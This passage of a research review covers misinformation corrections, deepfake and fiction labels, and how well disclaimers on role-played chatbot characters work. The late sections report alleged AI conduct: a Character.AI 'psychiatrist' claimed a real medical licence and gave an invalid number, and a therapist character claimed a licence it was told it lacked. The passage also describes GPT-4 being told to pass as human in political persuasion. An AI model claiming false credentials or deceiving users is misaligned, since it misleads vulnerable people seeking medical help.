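In the third experiment, the researchers showed British viewers a video generated from scratch with AI, in which an invented vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. The specific warning reduced the share who believed this because of the video from 87.5% to 56.0%. Without a comparison group, these figures do not measure how much the video still influenced viewers after the warning, but the drop is similar to the one in the second experiment.

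Some of the remaining influence comes from people who did not believe the warning, but people who believed it were also influenced. In the first experiment, viewers who accepted that the video was a deepfake rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, the same as all warned viewers. In the second, the 47 people who had received either warning and thought the video was a deepfake gave an average rating of 0.43, which leaves about 30% of the influence. Of these 47, 44.7% called Carter guilty because of what they had watched. In the third, half of the 30 people who believed the warning still relied on Palmer's confession.

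Not all of these viewers were certain, though, because the researchers included people who thought the video was only "maybe" a deepfake. Suppose a viewer would put the chance of guilt at 50% without the confession. If she is 80% sure that the confession is fake, she should raise her estimate to about 60%, because there is still a 20% chance that it is real. A guilt rating slightly above "impossible to say" can therefore be reasonable, and the video would have some influence even on a perfectly rational audience. A stricter test would include only viewers who were sure that the video was fake.

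People were often convinced by the video itself rather than by the warning. In the second experiment, 28 people who got the specific warning thought the video was a deepfake. Of these, 20 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 12 mentioned the warning. Better deepfakes have fewer defects to notice, so warnings may work less well on them. To a viewer, the real video with the specific warning is the same as a flawless deepfake, and it kept 64% of its influence. When the researchers put the false warning on the real video of Palmer, the average rating fell only from 2.00 to 1.56, which could be due to chance. The groups were too small to prove that warnings work less well on better fakes, but the results suggest it.

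### Specific and generic warnings

The generic warning reduced the deepfake's influence almost as much as the specific one did, but it did not make viewers more likely to think the video was fake. They apparently trusted the video less without deciding what was wrong with it.

The generic warning also lowered the guilt rating after the real video, by 0.69 points. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that platforms should avoid generic deepfake warnings because such warnings encourage cynicism about all video. Orchinik and Rand's general warning about chatbots could have the same drawback.

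A generic warning also leaves people to find the fake themselves, which they do badly. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) warned 365 British people that at least one of the five clips they were about to see was a deepfake. All five appeared to show the actor Tom Cruise. Only 21.6% of viewers selected just the one deepfake, close to the 20% expected from choosing one clip at random. Nearly half selected more than one clip, so they mistook at least one real video for a fake.

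Specific warnings avoid this problem only if they are accurate. The same warning that protected Carter from a fake confession also made people doubt his real one. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by claiming genuine footage is a deepfake, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend.

### Whether viewers were judging a story

Carter does not exist, and participants had no reason to think he did. They watched a fake video within an invented scenario, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that this "nested fiction" may have confused people about what counted as evidence. When a film shows a character committing a murder, viewers correctly call him guilty even though they know the film is fiction. Some participants may have treated the confession the same way, as showing what Carter had done in the story.

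The researchers reply that participants' written explanations dealt with the evidence and gave no sign of such confusion. This is weak reassurance, because people who took the video as part of the story and people who were fooled by it would both write that he admitted taking the money. The effect of the warning is better evidence. If everyone had treated the confession as part of the plot, a warning that it was fake should have made no difference, but it removed more than half of the video's influence. Such confusion could still explain much of the remaining influence. Settling the question would require a deepfake about a real event, with an answer that participants could get right or wrong.

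Participants may also have responded to what they thought the researchers wanted, since showing them a confession and then asking whether the man is guilty suggests that the confession matters. Others may have suspected that the warning was a trick. Clark and Lewandowsky found no such reasoning in the written answers, and they point out that the confession still influenced people who believed the warning. Those people can't have suspected a trick, but they may still have been trying to give a helpful answer.

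### A witness with fraud convictions

A follow-up study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, made it harder for participants to guess its purpose. In each of its two experiments, 1,250 British participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run accident, with statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician named Christian Whittaker. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen Whittaker driving the car, while a comparison group saw no video. Participants answered five questions on other matters, such as how well the police had done, before the questions about Whittaker's guilt.

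The warning stated that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely false. It reduced the video's influence in both experiments, but warned viewers remained well above the comparison group. Hiding the purpose of the questions therefore did not eliminate the effect. But Whittaker, like Carter, was fictional, so the objection about stories still applies.

The researchers also tested whether a warning works better when people have another reason to doubt the speaker. In the first experiment, they gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent and expected British viewers to find the Indian accent less credible. The viewers found it more credible, perhaps because they could more easily hear flaws in an artificial version of their own accent. The warning worked equally well with both accents.

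In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with several fraud convictions. The fraud convictions made people less likely to blame Whittaker, but the warning had a larger effect when the witness was introduced as a doctor. It accounted for 6.4% of the variation in guilt ratings in that case, compared with 1.0% when she had a criminal record.

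This is not very surprising, because if the video is fake, the woman never accused anybody and her honesty doesn't matter. Viewers who fully accepted the warning should have ended up with the same opinion of Whittaker whether the witness was a doctor or a convicted fraudster, so the warning had more influence to remove when she was a doctor. But viewers who learned both that the video was fake and that the witness was a convicted fraudster were still influenced about half as much as those who watched the doctor without a warning.

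The researchers suggest that the gap explanation accounts for this. Someone drove the car, and without the accusation viewers don't know who. The researchers could have tested this by giving some warned viewers evidence against another driver, as Johnson and Seifert did with evidence of arson, but neither experiment included such a group. The warning's wording may also have contributed, since content that is only "likely" to be false could still be true.

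### What applies to chatbots

The corrections and the specific deepfake warnings identified a particular falsehood, such as the paint in the closet or the confession in the bar. Most chatbot notices do not identify a specific false statement. Someone who keeps using what a chatbot told her after reading such a notice is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, unlike someone who blames an explosion on gas cylinders that were never there.

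The percentages in these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate the effects of chatbot notices. The experiments do show that people can accept a disclaimer without applying it, even when it identifies exactly what is false. A user who has to decide for herself which of a character's statements to discard has a harder task, though discarding them may leave her with less to explain. The gap explanation concerns events that need a cause, and she can drop a general claim about night flights without leaving an obvious gap. Anderson and colleagues' firefighter study is a better guide to such claims.

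The research applies most directly when a chatbot has said something false and someone corrects it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly blames a user's broken heating on a faulty valve. The evidence favours correcting the mistake at once and naming the real cause as well as ruling out the valve. A correction from the chatbot would also be better than one from a banner, if Walter and Tukachinsky's finding about corrections from the original source extends to machines.

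A general notice may be more useful when combined with such a correction. The follow-up study cites an experiment in which people read a misleading article written by AI. A warning that generative AI can make errors did not reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. But when people also read a correction afterwards, the warning made the correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the article's influence.

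## What readers come to believe from stories labelled as fiction

A detective novel set in Edinburgh may contain an invented murder, a real street and a remark about poisons that could be right or wrong. A fiction label applies equally to all three, so readers have to work out for themselves which parts are true.

The fiction label matters for what readers take from a story and apply elsewhere. This can be a background fact, such as how a poison works; an attitude, such as distrust of the police; or an impression of a whole group, such as what people with schizophrenia are like. Remembering details that are true only in the story, such as a detective's limp, doesn't give readers false beliefs about the world.

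### What a reader can reasonably take from a novel

Readers with no other information are often sensible to believe the factual details in a story. Realistic novelists tend to get street plans and tides right, partly because some readers will complain about mistakes. Teachers who use fiction depend on this accuracy. *Using Fictional Sources in the Classroom* (Marsh, Butler and Umanath, 2012) reports that laboratory experiments and classroom demonstrations both show fiction helping students learn accurate information, although the same stories also pass on their errors.

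How much a reader should believe from a story labelled as fiction depends on the kind of claim. A remark about tides deserves about as much trust as the author's research. An invented murder is no evidence of how common murder is, because the author could have invented ten or none. A story about a sacrifice may persuade a reader to value loyalty more. That isn't a mistake, even though nothing in the story happened, because she can judge for herself whether the sacrifice was worth making. A fiction label should therefore reduce a story's influence most on beliefs about how often things happen or what a group of people is like, less on beliefs about background facts, and little on values.

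### False claims from fictional characters

In 1997 the psychologists Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis gave students stories in which characters made weak, unsupported claims about the real world. Some claims were plainly false, for example that mental illness is contagious or that aerobic exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Reading the stories made students more willing to accept the claims when the story was set at another university, but not when it was set at their own, perhaps because they knew the setting and read more critically.

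Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, repeated the experiment exactly, three times. Students again came to accept what the characters said, but where the story was set made no consistent difference. The failure to replicate the effect of setting matters for disclaimers because the original result had suggested that readers who know enough about a story's setting will check its claims without prompting.

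One explanation is the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default, and that disbelieving it takes a separate effort. On this view, knowing that a story is fiction doesn't stop readers from believing its claims unless they apply that knowledge to each doubtful sentence, and someone enjoying a story has little reason to do so.

### Absorption and the fact-or-fiction label

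In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that stories change beliefs through absorption, which they called transportation. The reader's attention, feelings and mental images all focus on the story. She loses touch with facts that contradict it and is reluctant to stop and argue. Green and Brock measured absorption with a 15-item questionnaire that included questions about whether readers could easily picture the events and whether their minds had wandered.

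Three of their four experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Some students read that the story came from a newspaper, and others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, another group read that it was a doctor's dream. All the students then answered questions such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. Readers who were more absorbed in the story tended to give answers closer to what it implied. The label made no significant difference to beliefs or absorption in any of the three experiments.

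About a third of the students could not correctly identify the story's status afterwards, so this result does not show that fiction labels are useless. The most common mistake was to report that the events were true after reading the fiction label. Among students who answered correctly, the label sometimes made a difference. Out of about a dozen comparisons, the table lists every belief for which that difference was significant or nearly significant. Higher numbers mean beliefs closer to what the story implies.

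| Experiment | Belief | Newspaper label | Fiction label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (97 students) | Stabbings are common | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Second (69 students) | Psychiatric patients need restrictions (0 to 120) | 95.7 | 84.5 |
| Second | Crime doesn't pay (0 to 60) | 51.2 | 38.7 |
| Third (274 students) | Psychiatric patients need restrictions (0 to 120) | 98.3 | 88.7 |

The fiction label was associated with weaker beliefs in three of the four rows. For beliefs about psychiatric patients, the gap was about 10 points, compared with about 3 points between more and less absorbed readers in the same two experiments. A fiction label ought to matter for this kind of belief, which is about a group of people. But readers who knew the story was a dream averaged 95.2, barely below the newspaper group, which is hard to explain if readers were discounting invented events. People who remember a label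 may also differ in other ways from those who forget it.

The story was in fact true, so the fiction label was false. Green and Brock had adapted it from *How We Die*, a nonfiction book by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland. They suspect that some students who got the question wrong were giving their own opinion of whether the events had happened. If so, that opinion was correct.

To keep students from forgetting the label, the fourth experiment had them mark whether the story was fact or fiction before reading it, then showed them the right answer. Afterwards, only 1 of the 84 people in the fiction group got the label wrong. Green and Brock also used a new story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on an ice floe and refuse to harm each other. They added a comparison group of 135 people who read either an unrelated story or none. Agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship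 averaged 4.75 out of 7 among those who read about the boy and 4.50 in the comparison group.

The label again made no significant difference. But with about 80 readers per label, a difference had to be roughly 0.2 points to be significant, and the story's whole effect was only 0.25 points. A label that halved the effect would probably have gone undetected. Many of the statements were also about values, such as whether a person should die for their best friend, and readers can reasonably change their minds about those after reading a fable, whether or not its events happened.

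Green and Brock had clearer results for absorption. They made the story less absorbing for some readers by asking them to look for words too difficult for a fourth grader. These readers averaged 4.65 on the belief scale, while those who read normally averaged 4.86. Relative to the comparison group, the story influenced the distracted readers about 42% as much as it influenced the undistracted readers. The influence may have been weaker partly because the distracted readers followed the plot less closely, though two rough comprehension checks suggest this was not the main reason.

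In the second experiment, students also went back through "Murder at the Mall" and circled any passage that seemed false. The less absorbed readers circled 10.5 passages on average and the more absorbed readers 4.1. Green and Appel's (2024) review of this research still lists lower resistance to persuasion as a likely result of absorption. The more a story absorbs its readers, the less likely they are to look for statements to doubt, even if it is labelled as fiction.

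Most people may not read differently when they know a story is invented. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave each of 1,742 online participants a short story introduced as based on either true or fictional events, and found no difference in reading behaviour. Even so, the results of *Amazing but true*, another study of truth labels, suggest that people rely more on factual stories than on fictional ones when they update their beliefs about the world.

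### Errors that survive a warning

Questions about loyalty or psychiatric patients have no agreed answers, so it is hard to tell whether a reader has been misled. General knowledge is a better test because the answers can be checked. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio had students read stories containing both correct and incorrect information, then take a quiz about the real world. A character in such a story might dream of crossing the Atlantic, "the world's largest ocean". Someone who later gives that answer on the quiz is wrong and can't have been answering within the story, whereas viewers of the deepfakes about invented officials may have been.

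In the first of three experiments, Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors. The warning did not reduce the number of errors that students repeated on a quiz. In the second, they warned everyone and made some of the stories easier to read, to leave students more attention for checking facts. Students repeated just as many errors from the easier stories. In the third, students had to press a key whenever they detected an error, and they repeated fewer errors. They still repeated the errors they had caught 5% of the time, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*.

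Students can evidently spot many of the errors, but a warning at the start does not make them keep looking. The warning in these experiments also gave them more reason to check facts than an ordinary fiction label would, because it mentioned the errors.

Highlighting doubtful statements in a story can make readers more likely to repeat the errors later. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found this in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, where they highlighted the information that readers needed to evaluate. The highlighting presumably made the statements more memorable without making readers check them. A designer who puts a warning colour on a chatbot's factual claims would run the same risk.

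People can learn false facts from fiction even when they remember that the facts came from a story. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) read stories containing true and false facts to children in their first years of school. The older children were better at remembering where they had heard a fact, yet only they gave the stories' errors as answers on a general knowledge test.

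Some of this learning is more reasonable than it appears. A student who doesn't know which ocean is largest, but knows that authors rarely get such facts wrong, has a decent reason to accept the story's answer. The experimenters planted far more errors than a published novel would normally contain. This reason doesn't apply to students who already knew that the Pacific is the largest, though, and Marsh and Fazio note that readers rely on fiction even when it contradicts relatively well-known facts.

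Specific warnings about misinformation have worked better. In the two experiments of *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, students studied accurate history texts and watched clips from popular films, some of which contradicted the texts. Before each clip, they received a specific warning about the misinformation, a general warning or no warning. When tested on the texts a week later, students often gave the film's version instead. The specific warning largely prevented this, while the general warning did little to stop it.

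David Rapp and colleagues (2014) put accurate and inaccurate statements about the real world into realistic stories and into fantasy and science fiction. Readers made less use of the inaccurate statements from the unrealistic stories, perhaps because the unrealistic details kept reminding them that they were reading fiction. A label at the front of a realistic story reminds them only once. Nikita Salovich and Rapp (2020) found a similar reduction in the use of inaccurate information when they asked people, before reading, to reflect on how easily such information influences them. Like the warning about continued influence that helped students with the minibus story, this instruction is about the reader's own susceptibility.

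### The average effect of stories

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined experiments that measured how much a story persuaded its audience. Across 37 results from 7,376 people, the correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with it was 0.17 for beliefs, equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, although only five studies measured behaviour.

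They also compared fictional with nonfictional stories. According to The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?*, Braddock and Dillard could not conclude that fiction changes beliefs, but found that it does change attitudes. This would fit readers who refuse to take facts from a novel but let it affect their sympathies, though not the students who picked up the false idea that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. The comparison is weak because it sets some studies against others, and studies of fiction may differ from studies of true stories in their topics, audiences and quality. To isolate the effect of a label, researchers have to give everyone the same story and change only the label, as Green and Brock did.

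A newer and larger review, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), leaves little doubt that drama can change beliefs. It covers experiments from 2009 to 2020 on films, television, radio dramas and podcasts. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, these productions moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations and attitudes by 0.28. Those made purely to entertain had about the same overall effect as those made to teach (0.24 and 0.23). Audiences generally know that sitcoms and feature films are invented, so this knowledge cannot have eliminated the effect.

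The effects were much smaller in field experiments (0.11, with an interval that includes zero) than in the laboratory (0.32), where people have to sit through the whole programme. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between stories and plain messages with the same content, though only 14 comparisons tested this. Much of what these audiences came to believe was true, since several productions promoted vaccination.

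### When the doubt fades before the story

A label that works at first may stop working later. In 1949 Carl Hovland and colleagues reported the first evidence of the sleeper effect. They studied American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film, and found that some of their opinions had moved further towards the film's position after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers suspected that the soldiers had forgotten where the information came from. But when Hovland and Walter Weiss tested that idea in 1951, most people could still name the source after the delay.

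Psychologists therefore changed their explanation. People remember both the message and their reason for doubting it, but the link between the two weakens, so thinking about the topic brings back only the message. They can still recall the source if asked. Albarracín and colleagues (2017) write that the effect can occur when the message is otherwise strong and the reason for doubting it becomes harder to remember.

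Suppose Captain Reyes's stories raise a user's belief that night flights are dangerous by 12 points, and a notice after the chat lowers it by 10. The belief is then 2 points above where it began, so a sixth of the stories' influence remains. Two weeks later, the stories' effect has faded to 8 points, and the notice's effect has faded faster, to 2. The belief is now 6 points above where it began, and three quarters of the stories' current influence remains. Psychologists call this rise from 2 points to 6 an absolute sleeper effect. In a relative sleeper effect, the influence falls over time, but more slowly than it does among people who never had a reason for doubt.

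The effect does not appear reliably. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion grew more over time when the arguments and the reason for doubt had both made a strong initial impression. Persuasion can recover only if the message was convincing and the doubt held it back. Persuasion also grew more among people who were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message rather than before.

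In 17 experiments published in 1988, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues also found that a warning about a source has a more lasting effect before the message than after it. A reader who already knows that a source is unreliable can question each claim as she reads, and a claim she rejects is less likely to influence her later. If she finds out only at the end, she has already taken in the claims. She can then discount them, but that correction is a separate memory and can fade separately from what she read.

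In research on advertising labels, labels that came after the content lowered people's opinion of the brand far more than earlier labels did. But the effect of a late notice is also the most likely to wear off, so this advantage may not last.

A notice before a story works better than one after it only if people use it while they read. Marsh and Fazio's students were warned but did not look for errors, so an early notice may be no better than a late one when the story is absorbing. Learning the truth afterwards does not necessarily remove a story's influence either. Luttrell, who interviewed Melanie Green for his podcast *Opinion Science*, cites 2011 work by Green and a colleague in which stories remained persuasive after people learned that they were false.

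*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) provides the main evidence that fiction's effect on beliefs grows over time. The 81 participants read either a story containing true and false claims about the real world or an unrelated control story. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs immediately after reading, and a larger one in a group that answered two weeks later.

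Appel and Richter also asked people how certain they were. Certainty was lower than normal just after the story but had recovered two weeks later. Readers seem to have felt some doubt at first, then lost it but kept the belief. This resembles a sleeper effect, except that nobody added a notice after the story. The only reason for doubt was that the story was fiction, which readers could tell from the start. Based on the older experiments, belief would be expected to grow little or not at all in that case. Appel and Richter conclude instead that readers absorb the claims into their general knowledge of the world.

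The experiment was small, with 81 people divided between two stories and two testing times, and it tested different people at each time. Rahmani and colleagues' review found no such growth on average. The dramas they reviewed had an effect of 0.27 standard deviations when measured immediately and 0.20 when measured more than a day later, but the difference was not significant. The effect declined in almost all the studies that measured it in both the short and long term. Most of the dramas were not full of planted falsehoods, so the review is not a direct replication of the experiment, but its results support lasting effects much better than growing ones.

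## Role-played characters and notices that their words are fiction

Unlike the readers and viewers in these fiction experiments, people who use role-played characters can talk with them. Somebody writes a description of a persona, sometimes only a line long, and a language model produces what such a person might say next. Some personas are modelled on celebrities or dead relatives. Users of Character.AI have made more than 18 million characters, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

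A captain in a novel tells every reader the same thing, but a user can ask the role-played Captain Reyes about a flight the user is booked on for Thursday night. The answer is then about a real plane, which the user may or may not board.

No person chose or checked each line of that answer, either. A novelist chooses every sentence and probably checks the background facts, but the person who described the captain never sees the conversation, and the company that trained the model didn't write it. The answer's accuracy therefore depends on the model. The model is often accurate, but it also has to sound like the captain, and a captain who distrusts night flying is unlikely to recite the statistics on how safe it is.

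Characters can also talk about today's news, weather and opinion polls, so a notice to treat everything they say as fiction is, taken literally, partly wrong. A user who gets the correct football score from a character learns that the notice is exaggerated and may then apply it less strictly to everything else the character says.

### Conversation as make-believe

Many people confide in chatbots that they know are not people. Some philosophers explain this with Kendall Walton's 1990 theory of fiction, in which a story works like a prop in a children's game. Children playing doctor can use a cup as a stethoscope, and the text of *The Idiot* requires readers to imagine that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's text is also a prop, but one that changes with what the user writes. It describes Ayrin, a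 woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo but told a reporter, "I don't actually believe he's real." She gave Leo a personality and told him about her real life, and the chatbot, writing as Leo, added that he had two other lovers.

Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, gives a fuller account in "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2026. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he challenges the view that fluent text is evidence of a mind. Feelings and perceptions seem to depend on having a living body, which a chatbot lacks. He proposes that people often pretend to be talking to someone with thoughts and experiences, as they do with other fictional characters. An earlier paper, *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*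 (Krueger and Roberts, 2024), counts what people imagine the chatbot is doing while they are away as part of this pretence.

The account explains why people grow fond of a chatbot yet wipe its memory without misgivings. But Roberts also sees a danger, according to the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*. These characters give opinions on real events and can seem friendly and convincing even when they are unreliable, so they may persuade users of things that are "false, unjustified, or unethical". This is a philosophical argument, and Roberts did not measure anyone's beliefs.

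If he is right, most users already know they are pretending, so a fiction label is largely redundant for them. But they are pretending only that somebody is there. A user can be sure that Captain Reyes doesn't exist and still believe what the captain tells her about runway lighting.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and have meaning only within the make-believe. Yet people can still gain knowledge from them through what he calls quasi-testimony, which he compares to learning from scientific instruments. On this view, users learn from the conversation only through the pretence, so the pretence does not stop the conversation from affecting their beliefs.

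It is unclear how many users are really pretending. Voinea and colleagues rely mostly on quotations from individual users, and people who can describe their own pretence so clearly may not be typical. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025), a reply to these philosophers, accepts that the comparison with fiction is illuminating but denies that it resolves the worries about dependency, exploitation and delusion. Voinea and colleagues would agree with much of this. They think that companies design companions to blur the line between fiction and reality, and that companies share responsibility for foreseeable harm because, unlike a novelist, they can monitor and change their product after release.

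### Facts that leave the story

The simplest way for a character to change a user's beliefs despite a notice is to state something about the real world that the user remembers and later uses. Marsh and Fazio's students remembered and later used errors from printed stories in this way.

Conversation could make this better or worse. Unlike a reader of a novel, the user can ask whether a claim is true, but the answer comes from the same model that made the claim. The model may step out of the role and correct the error, or stay in the role and defend it with another. The user's stake in the answer could also help. The warnings in the forewarning experiments were about persuasion, not fiction, but they worked best on topics with immediate consequences for the listener. If the same holds for fiction notices, someone asking about her own flight might take a notice more seriously than someone reading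 about a flight in a thriller.

### Liking the character

A fiction label gives people no reason to like a character less, since they like many characters they know are invented. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, people also felt about as warmly toward the chatbot with the AI-identity label as without it. Liking could affect belief if people argue less with characters they like, or go along with them to avoid seeming rude. Although nobody is really there to offend, the character can be offended within the pretence, and Roberts's account implies that people respond to the pretence.

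People tend to like those who resemble them, and political campaigns might exploit this by having a model write in the voice of the reader's own party. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,955 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 187 words for or against three positions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good answer to illegal immigration. The researchers told the model to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican for some messages, and gave it no role for others.

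The role made little difference on average. Compared with messages written without a role, those in the voice of the reader's own party moved opinion 1.2 points more on a 100-point scale when they argued for a position, and 1.3 points less when they argued against one. Neither difference was statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a gain of up to about 3.4 points when arguing for a position and 0.9 when arguing against one, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit.

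The voice did matter on some issues. Messages claiming that elections are rigged moved readers 4.3 points further when written in the voice of the reader's own party rather than the other party's. For messages against vaccine mandates, the difference was 3.7 points. Both differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The experiment is a weak test of how persuasive a likeable character can be. The researchers told the model not to mention parties or reveal its affiliation, and readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Readers who don't recognize a voice as their own side's can hardly be swayed by the resemblance. The researchers also used no named persona or conversation, and they told the model to pass as human, so readers saw no notice of any kind.

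Jillian Fisher and colleagues studied something closer to a conversation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). About 300 Americans discussed political questions with either a model instructed to answer as a partisan of the left or the right, or a neutral model. People moved towards the partisan model's side, even when it was not their own party's. But a partisan model also makes partisan arguments, so the study cannot separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the arguments.

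### The user's own lines

Character.AI's notice, as Voinea and colleagues quote it, warns that "everything Characters say is made up". It doesn't cover the user's own messages, which are about half of the messages in a role-play.

Irving Janis and Bert King showed why this could matter in *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954). They asked male college students to play sincere advocates of a position and give an informal talk on it from a prepared outline. The topics were how many cinemas would stay in business, how much meat the country would have, and how soon there would be a cure for the common cold. Each student spoke on one topic and heard other students speak on the other two, so speakers and listeners got the same basic material.

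The speakers' opinions on cinemas and meat moved further towards the assigned position than the listeners' did, but there was no such difference on the common cold. The students who spoke about colds had mostly kept to the outline, while the others had added their own arguments and examples, so Janis and King suspected that improvising had changed people's minds. In a follow-up published in 1956, they had some students improvise a talk from a script, others read the script aloud and others read it silently. The improvisers changed their opinions most, although they were less satisfied with their performance than those who read aloud, which makes pride in a good speech an unlikely explanation.

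Psychologists call this self-persuasion. Someone who has to argue a case looks for reasons that sound convincing to her and neglects the reasons against it. She knows better than any stranger what will convince her, and afterwards the reasons feel like her own because she thought of them herself. The readers of invented case studies about firefighters may have kept their new beliefs in a similar way, by thinking of explanations that still seemed convincing after the debriefing.

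A later experiment is even closer to a chat with a character. In 1965 Janis and Leon Mann asked 14 young women who smoked to play a patient learning that she had lung cancer, while the experimenter played the doctor. Another 12 smokers only listened to a recording of such a session. Two weeks later, the women who had played the patient reported smoking about ten fewer cigarettes a day, and the listeners about five fewer. The groups were small and the women reported their own smoking. Smoking does cause lung cancer, so the role-play also taught them nothing false. But the women reported smoking less even though they all knew that the doctor and the diagnosis were fictional.

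How far this applies to chatbots depends on what the user writes. A user who plays a nervous passenger opposite Captain Reyes may come up with reasons to fear night flights that the captain never mentioned. If she plays a sceptical co-pilot, she argues against the captain and could end up less worried than before. One-word replies involve hardly any improvisation. Janis and King also assigned participants their positions, whereas a chatbot user picks her own role and may choose one that fits her existing views.

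A notice aimed at this problem would have to tell people that reasons they invent while playing a part can stay with them. The specific warning in the minibus experiment was similar and had some success, but whether such a notice would work for role-play is unknown.

### An experiment that would settle more

No experiment described so far tested whether labeling a character as fictional changes what people believe about the real world after talking to it. The estimates for such characters are therefore extrapolated, mostly from studies of printed stories and of chatbots that argue without a persona.

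A direct test would need the same three groups as any estimate of remaining influence, with Captain Reyes as the speaker. Researchers should ask participants about facts with known answers, leaving at least some of the questions until days later. A fourth group could get the same claims from a plain chatbot, to separate the effect of the character from the effect of the information. The researchers would also need to save what users wrote. If people changed their minds most when they had supplied the arguments themselves, a better-worded notice about the character's lines would do little good.

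### The character who claimed a licence

Claims to real credentials are the hardest for a fiction label to neutralize. In a novel, "I am a doctor" is true within the story and nobody asks the character for a registration number, but a user chatting with a role-played doctor can ask for one.

Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. According to the board's petition, a state investigator tested the site by searching for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told her that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie allegedly mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could judge if medication might help, she allegedly replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

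The petition alleges that Emilie went on to claim a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and full registration in the United Kingdom. When the investigator asked whether she was also licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave a licence number, which the state says is not valid. By 17 April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

Pennsylvania is asking the court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine and to issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, according to the state's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*.

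Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit but defended its notices in a statement quoted in NPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor*. It described the characters as user-created, fictional and meant for entertainment. It said that "prominent disclaimers in every chat" remind users that a character is not a real person and that its words are fiction, and that other notices warn against relying on characters for professional advice.

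On the company's account, users saw a fiction label and a fallibility notice, which gave a careful user enough information to dismiss Emilie's claim to be licensed. But Emilie's answers contradicted the notices. The investigator's question about Pennsylvania was about the real world, and a user in his place could easily assume the reply was too. The reply was also specific and came right after the question, whereas the notice was general and had appeared earlier. Even a user who doesn't believe Emilie is licensed may believe the diagnosis, because a tired and unhappy person can recognize herself in a description of depression no matter who offers it. The character description also casts the user as the patient, so she begins the role-play by supplying her own symptoms.

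None of this shows that anyone was deceived. The investigator was running a test, and the count of interactions does not show how many people were involved or what they believed. The lawsuit may never settle the question, because the Pennsylvania law does not require the state to show that the conduct injured anyone. A court could rule against the company even if no user had believed Emilie.

Earlier tests suggest that a character can claim a professional licence even when its creator did not intend it to. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, and its allies asked the US Federal Trade Commission and state officials to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform. They alleged that characters were presenting themselves as licensed professionals. The federation had built its own therapist character on Meta's platform and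 instructed it that it was not licensed, but reported that the character claimed a licence anyway. Like Pennsylvania's investigator, these testers recorded what characters say, not how ordinary users interpret it.

Kentucky's attorney general had sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. The complaint is mainly about children and accuses the company of exposing minors to harm in violation of consumer protection and privacy law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) cites the complaint's figure of more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18 by March 2025. Labels on advertising barely helped children recognize it, which suggests that fiction labels on characters may not help them much either, though the two tasks are different. The company has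 since removed open-ended chat for users it identifies as minors.

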